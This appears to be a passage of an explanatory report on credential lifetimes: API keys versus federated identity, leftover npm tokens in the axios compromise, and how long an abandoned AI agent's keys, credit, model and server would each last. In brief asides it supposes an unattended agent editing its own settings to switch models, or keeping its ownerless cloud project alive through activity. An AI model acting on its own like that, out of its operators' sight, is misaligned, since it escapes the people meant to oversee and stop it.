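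OpenAI also accepts a certificate instead of an identity token, which works on more kinds of machine. The program then has to keep a private key, which is again a long-lived secret that someone could steal. OpenAI doesn't check certificate issuers' published lists of revoked certificates, so a thief could keep using a stolen certificate and its key to get tokens until the certificate expired, unless an administrator changed the OpenAI settings.

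People who publish software from their own computers can't use trusted publishing, because it accepts only automated jobs on supported platforms. npm instead gives them a login session that lasts two hours (GitHub, *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). Socket, a software security company, reports that npm is working on support for automated platforms beyond GitHub Actions and GitLab.

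Some services accept only keys. The weather service in the first section's example might be too small to build a federation system, and the travel company couldn't build one for it. Even OpenAI requires a stored key for its administration interface, which can create other keys and change an organisation's settings. Anthropic's federation, by contrast, covers administration too.

Setting up federation also takes much longer than pasting in a key. To use it with Anthropic, an administrator has to create a trusted provider, a service account and a rule, although a guided form now creates all three. If an exchange fails, the program gets the message "Authentication failed", whichever check it failed. Anthropic does this so that outsiders can't work out the rule by trial and error. Administrators can usually find the reason in a log. A developer in a hurry may still prefer a key, or write a broad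 rule that accepts every job in the company.

OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* describes automated publishing as "balanced, but complex". For security-critical packages with a few trusted maintainers, it suggests publishing by hand, although this slows releases.

### Old keys left behind after the switch

A company that sets up federation without deleting its old keys gains very little, because a thief can still use them. The company's own program may also keep using an old key. Anthropic's software library looks for an API key before it tries federation, so the program will use a key left in a job's settings. Because the program works normally, the owner may think it has switched. Anthropic therefore tells customers to remove the key from every place that supplies it, check which credential the program uses, and only then delete the key. Codex gives federation priority over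 a stored key, which avoids the mix-up, but anyone who has a copy of the old key can still use it.

The developers of axios, a popular JavaScript package, had set up trusted publishing for its current version, but their publishing job still supplied a long-lived npm token. When both are present, npm uses the token. According to SecurityWeek, attackers took over the main developer's npm account in March 2026 and used a long-lived token to publish versions of axios containing malware, bypassing the automated job. United Nations University's *When trust becomes a weapon* gives the same account of the leftover token.

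Datadog counts a stored key only when a GitHub job successfully uses it, so its figures can't be used to estimate how common leftover keys are. Some of the 54% of organisations that appear to use only keyless access to AWS may still have old keys that nobody deleted.

npm is now taking powers away from the stored tokens that remain. Since 31 July 2026, tokens that skip two-factor authentication can no longer create other tokens, add maintainers to a package or change its trusted publishing settings (GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026)). They can still publish new versions directly, but Akeyless reports that this will end in January 2027.

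## Whether an abandoned AI agent's keys would outlast its operator's attention

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to decide what to do next and then does it, for example by searching the web, editing a file or updating a database. Its *operator* is the person or company that set it up. An operator can abandon an agent just by no longer checking on it. The agent may keep running, like the forgotten program that copies exchange rates every night, or it may stop and leave behind files that still contain its keys.

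Nobody appears to have measured how long the keys of abandoned agents keep working. The issuers' rules suggest that many of these keys would last for years without anyone's attention. The agent would usually stop sooner, because its account ran out of money or its model became unavailable.

### The keys in an agent's files

A small charity might run an agent that reads new medical papers every night and writes summaries. At each step, the agent's program sends its notes to a model company such as OpenAI and receives a reply containing the next action. If that action is a web search, the program sends the query to a search service, using a different key. The agent has five credentials: a key for the model, a key for the cloud company that hosts the server, a GitHub token for saving the summaries, a login for a database of papers, and the search key.

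Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The operator lists the tools in a configuration file, and the setup guides for several popular tools show the key typed directly into that file. Keys for many services can therefore end up in one file, and some developers publish that file with the rest of their code.

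GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked when the company found them. The others probably include revoked keys, example keys copied from guides, and secrets that GitGuardian could not test. Some of the untested secrets may work, so the true share is probably higher.

Google API keys made up 19.2% of the working secrets and PostgreSQL database logins 14%, according to GitGuardian's summary. Keys for Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search, which agents use to search or read the web, made up another 34%. GitHub doesn't block Google API keys or database logins by default, which may be one reason they were the most common.

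Agents can also leave keys outside their configuration files. The agent program OpenClaw keeps each agent's files in a folder called a workspace, and in early 2026 GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in workspaces that were public. One was a token that gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documents on Notion, a note-keeping service. An operator who remembers to clear the configuration file may not think to check the workspace.

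None of these counts shows how many of the agents had been abandoned. Many of the working keys presumably belonged to people who were using them that week.

### A valid key on an empty account

An issuer may accept a key long after the account has run out of money, and an agent may fail even when its key and account are both in order. *Tier 1 Postpay project returns 429 "prepayment credits are depleted"*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a key that passed authentication, but every request to the model failed because the account had no credit. A scanner would count that key as live, although nobody could use it to run the model.

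Most new customers of the large model companies pay in advance. The table is based on OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* and Google's *Billing*, which covers Gemini.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused credit expires after | 1 year, or 180 days if bought in Japan after 13 November 2026 | 1 year | 1 year |
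| Automatic top-up | on unless the customer turns it off during setup | off until the customer turns it on | off until the customer turns it on |
| When the credit runs out | requests fail with a billing error | requests fail | every key on the billing account stops working for Gemini |
| Who pays afterwards instead | some older accounts | organisations with an invoicing arrangement | some accounts, which Google is moving to prepayment |

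Whether automatic top-ups are on by default could affect how long an abandoned agent keeps running more than any rule about keys. If a customer accepts OpenAI's defaults, the company charges the card whenever the balance falls below a threshold, so the agent can continue until the card expires or the bank refuses a payment. At Anthropic, the agent would stop when the first credit purchase ran out, unless the operator had turned on top-ups.

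An idle OpenAI account might even keep buying credit, because the system would presumably charge the card again if the old credit expired and the balance dropped below the threshold. OpenAI's guide doesn't describe this case.

Without top-ups, an agent can lose its funding because its operator stops monitoring it. One user complained on OpenAI's forum in a post titled *$1,060 in Prepaid API Credits Expired Without a Single Notification*. According to OpenAI, cancelling a prepaid billing plan turns off top-ups but leaves the remaining credit usable, so this doesn't stop the agent at once.

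Some stoppages are temporary. If a new paying customer's spending reaches $250, Google pauses their access to Gemini for the rest of the month and restores it on the first of the next month. OpenAI customers can set a monthly limit on top-ups, which has a similar effect. An abandoned agent could therefore stop for two weeks and then resume on its own, provided the program keeps retrying.

An agent at a large company is much less likely to run out of credit, because it shares an account with employees who are still working and who keep the balance up or pay the monthly invoice. They could easily overlook the few dollars a day that a forgotten agent spends. Google also has a free tier for some models, so a project that has never had billing set up has no credit to exhaust.

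### When the model company retires the model

An agent's settings usually name a particular model, and model companies withdraw older models. Once a model is withdrawn, requests for it fail even if the key is valid and the account has credit. Anthropic's service returns a "not found" error, according to the company's *Model deprecations*.

The eight Claude models that Anthropic retired in 2026 lasted between 12 and 25 months, counting from the dates in their names. Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year and Sonnet 4.5 about 14 months. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in January 2027, after 29 months. An operator who adopted one of these models late would have had less time before it was retired.

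Both companies email customers who are using a model before retiring it, and Anthropic does so at least 60 days ahead. The notice makes no difference if nobody reads the email. Using a model's undated name doesn't avoid the retirement either, at least for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, because Anthropic retires that name together with the dated one.

Companies also withdraw the systems that agents run on. OpenAI's *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025) announced that the company's older system for building agents would end on 26 August 2026, and OpenAI set an end date of 30 November 2026 for another, Agent Builder. Somebody has to rewrite any agent built on either system. On the automation platform Make, workflows that use a retired Claude model fail when they run, according to Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*.

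An abandoned agent could keep running after its model is retired. Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades from March 2026 for some customers using GPT-4o through its Azure cloud, according to the tracking site *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, so an unattended agent there might have continued on a newer model. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that programs can read, and an agent with permission to edit its own settings could in principle switch models before the deadline. An agent that runs a downloaded model on its own machine doesn't depend on the model company.

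Suppose the charity stops checking on its agent on 1 December 2026. The agent spends 40 cents a day from $50 of credit bought that morning. Its key has no expiry date, and Anthropic has promised not to retire the model it uses, Claude Fable 5.2, before 9 November 2027.

| What ends | Date | Days without attention |
|---|---|---|
| The credit, without top-ups | 5 April 2027 | 125 |
| The model, if top-ups keep the account funded | 9 November 2027 at the earliest | at least 343 |
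| Anthropic's acceptance of the key | no date | no limit |

The example assumes that the server stays up, the other four credentials keep working and nobody intervenes. If the agent spent 10 cents a day, the $50 would last 500 days, but the $13.50 left after a year would expire. In every version, the key remains valid after the agent has stopped.

### What happens to an unpaid server

When a customer stops paying, hosting companies may refuse requests, as model companies do, but they may also delete the customer's machines and data. AWS closes a suspended account if the customer doesn't reinstate it within 30 days. After another 60 days, the closure becomes permanent and AWS deletes the account's contents. An answer on AWS's forum, *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, adds that every request to AWS's services fails during the suspension, but running machines aren't deleted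 immediately.

A key from a suspended AWS account looks revoked to a scanner, but it would presumably work again if somebody paid the overdue bill. Customers who pay by credit card normally get their services back within minutes. If the bill stays unpaid, AWS permanently closes the account about 90 days after the suspension, and its keys are then useless.

A commenter on AWS's support page says they used several AWS services while preparing for an exam, then put the exam off and forgot to shut the services down. The bill went unpaid and AWS suspended the account. An AI agent abandoned on a rented server could end in the same way.

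Google Cloud suspends everything attached to a billing account after missed payments, although it warns in *Resolve Cloud Billing issues* that some machines may keep running for a while. If billing is disabled, all paid services in the project stop, and Google Cloud says it can't recover any resources it removes while billing is off. In *My VM was deleted by system due to delay payment about 30days*, elec2rak reports losing a machine with almost ten years of data.

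If the hosting company deletes the charity's server, that copy of the agent's keys is gone, but the GitHub token, the search key and the model key still work for anyone who has another copy. GitGuardian found a similar problem with exposed Docker registries, the servers where companies store container images. About 18% of the exposed registries it found had gone offline within weeks, but in several cases their credentials still worked.

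Google Cloud also marks a project for deletion as soon as all its owners are gone, for example because their Google accounts no longer exist, and deletes it about 30 days later. Exceptions include projects with recent API activity or a linked billing account, so a working agent can prevent the deletion of its own ownerless project by continuing to send requests. A project that belongs to an organisation never counts as ownerless, even if the only person who knew about it has left.

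A bill as small as three cents a month, which was typical in Truffle Security's AWS study, can be charged to a card for years without the cardholder noticing.

### What would end each key first

The next table shows the first event likely to stop each credential from working under the issuers' rules described earlier, if its owner does nothing. The entries apply if the credential hasn't leaked and the default settings are unchanged.

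| Credential | If the agent keeps running | If the agent has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI key, or Anthropic key set to "Never" | no automatic end | no automatic end |
| Older Gemini key | Google's planned withdrawal of the type | the same |
| AWS access key | closure of the account for an unpaid bill | the same, if there is a bill |
| GitHub fine-grained token | expiry after 30 days | the same |
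| GitHub classic token without an end date | no automatic end | removal after a year without use |
| PostgreSQL login | deletion of the database | the same |
| Slack token | no automatic end | no automatic end |

If the charity's agent used a fine-grained GitHub token, the token would expire a month after its creation, well before the agent's credit ran out. The agent could then no longer save its summaries, but it might keep reading papers and paying for the model's work. Losing the search key would do less harm, because the agent could still summarise papers already in the database.

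Rules that cancel unused keys matter only once the agent stops. If it keeps sending requests that fail for lack of credit, it's unclear whether an issuer would count them as use.

Some of these keys could stop working sooner if they leaked. If the charity published its configuration file on GitHub, OpenAI would probably disable the model key soon afterwards, but the database login would keep working.

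### The chance that all five keys still work

An estimate for the whole set needs a yearly rate at which keys end, and the only one available comes from leaked keys. Old leaked keys in GitGuardian's retests stopped working at about 8.6% a year. If each of the agent's five keys had that chance of ending, independently of the others, the chance that all five still worked after *t* years would be

0.914^(5*t*).

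This gives a 64% chance that all five keys still work after one year and a 41% chance after two. The chance falls to one half after about 1.5 years, compared with 7.7 years for a single key, because the agent fails as soon as any one of its keys does.

A stranger who finds the agent's files is in a much better position, because one working key may be enough. Of the keys that worked when they leaked in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. (It's a coincidence that this matches the one-year figure above.) If each of the five keys independently had a 64% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.36^5, or 99%.

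Both calculations treat the keys as independent, which is doubtful because one event can disable several at once. When a Gemini customer's credit reaches zero, every key in every project on the billing account stops working for Gemini. An operator who hears about a break-in may revoke all five keys in one afternoon, and an expired bank card can cut off the server, the model and the search service in the same month. The table compares two extremes: fully independent keys, and keys that always stop working at the same time.

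| | Independent keys | Keys that all end together |
|---|---|---|
| All five work after one year | 64% | 91% |
| All five work after two years | 41% | 84% |
| A stranger finds at least one live key | 99% | 64% |

If keys tend to stop working at the same time but don't always, the answer lies between the columns. Shared causes therefore make the agent more likely to keep all its keys, but make a stranger less likely to find any that still work among old ones.

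Using one rate for every key is an even bigger simplification. If one of the five is a GitHub token with the default 30-day lifetime, the chance that all five work after a year is zero. If all five are types that never expire, that chance may be well above 64%.

The rates may not apply to private keys either. Researchers warn about leaked keys and issuers can revoke them automatically, so private keys could last longer. But many leaked keys seem to belong to abandoned experiments, and a company with a rotation schedule may replace its private keys much sooner. The 8.6% figure also comes from keys that had already survived for two or three years, so it could be too low for new ones.

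A stranger who opens a random public configuration file would have less than a 99% chance of finding a live key, because the 64% applies only to keys known to have worked. If each of five secrets had an 8.8% chance of working, the rate GitGuardian found for MCP files, the chance of at least one live key would be 37%. This estimate is also rough, because a file copied from a guide may contain only invented keys, while a working agent's file may contain only real ones.

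### How organisations retire their agents

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes cloud security, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. Only 21% said their companies had a formal process for retiring AI agents. Over the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once.

*Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026) reports a survey in which 52% of respondents had a process for creating agents and 19% were highly confident that agents were fully retired when no longer needed. Simko wrote the article for Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

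These results are weaker evidence of abandonment than they may seem. An agent's creator may use it every day without the security team knowing it exists. A company without a formal process may still delete an agent's keys when a project ends. In addition, 68% of respondents said they reviewed permissions periodically, which could catch some old keys. Simko's example of an agent that keeps its database access after everyone has forgotten it is hypothetical.

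Other surveys ask about the keys more directly:

- A third of organisations were unsure how often anyone rotated their agents' credentials, and 9% said this happened rarely or never, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026). Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) gives the number of respondents as 228.
- In a survey of more than 285 professionals, 44% relied on static API keys for agents, and 21% kept an up-to-date list of the agents they were running, according to Strata (2026), which sells identity software.
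- SecurityBrief reports that 78% of organisations had no formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities, the accounts and credentials that AI systems use. This comes from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the security company Oasis.

In a survey of over 500 security professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 74% of organisations used agents or other automations that required credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*.

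More than half of respondents to the rotation survey also said agents at least sometimes inherited access meant for people or other systems. This could shorten a key's life, because an agent using an employee's personal Anthropic key loses access when the employee does.

These surveys record what professionals believe or say about their organisations. None counted abandoned agents or tested their keys. A direct measurement would need a list of agents, the date when each operator stopped checking, and repeated tests of every key. Companies could do this with their own logs, but none seems to have published the result.

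The nearest documented case is the leaked private key for Crusher.dev, the unmaintained software-testing tool mentioned earlier. Crusher.dev wasn't an AI agent, but its key clearly remained valid after its operator stopped paying attention.

### Giving agents an identity instead of keys

Some companies are trying to avoid stored keys by giving each agent its own identity. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* describes this approach for Claude Tag, an agent that takes part in a company's Slack channels. When the agent needs to reach one of the company's systems, Anthropic signs a token that lasts 10 minutes and names the organisation and the agent. The name follows the format of WIMSE, a standards project at the Internet Engineering Task Force for identifying programs across companies' systems.

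A separate part of Anthropic's system attaches the credential to the request, so the model never receives it and can't copy it into a file. The company can also see in its logs which agent made a request, which might not be possible with a shared API key.

If the company forgets an agent that is still running in a channel, Anthropic continues to sign new tokens whenever the agent needs them, as with other programs that renew their own access. Access ends when an administrator removes the connection. Claude then stops using a cloud role within about a minute, though AWS credentials it has already obtained can last up to an hour. A stranger who found the agent's old files would have no key to steal.

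### Keys, money and maintenance

An abandoned agent's keys may outlast its operator's attention because many of the keys an agent might hold don't expire by default, and owners seldom revoke keys they have forgotten. GitGuardian emails owners about keys leaked in public, but the owner of a key held by a private agent wouldn't get that warning.

The argument that money would run out or maintenance would lapse first is also strong, but it applies more to the agent than to its keys. Prepaid credit lasts a year at most without top-ups, and recent Claude models have stayed available for one to two years. Few agents that depend on a hosted model could run for five years without somebody changing a setting.

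Which limit comes first probably depends on the operator. If a hobbyist bought $10 of credit from Anthropic and left automatic top-ups off, the agent might stop within weeks. If a company pays by monthly invoice, its agent is more likely to run until the model is retired, unless an expired token stops it sooner. An agent that uses a downloaded model on an office computer could run until the machine breaks or somebody unplugs it.

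In all three cases, keys without an expiry date would probably still be valid when the agent stopped. The database login could still expose the data, even if the model account were empty. The model key would be harmless while the account was empty, but if a colleague added credit for a new project a year later, anyone with a copy of the old key could spend it.
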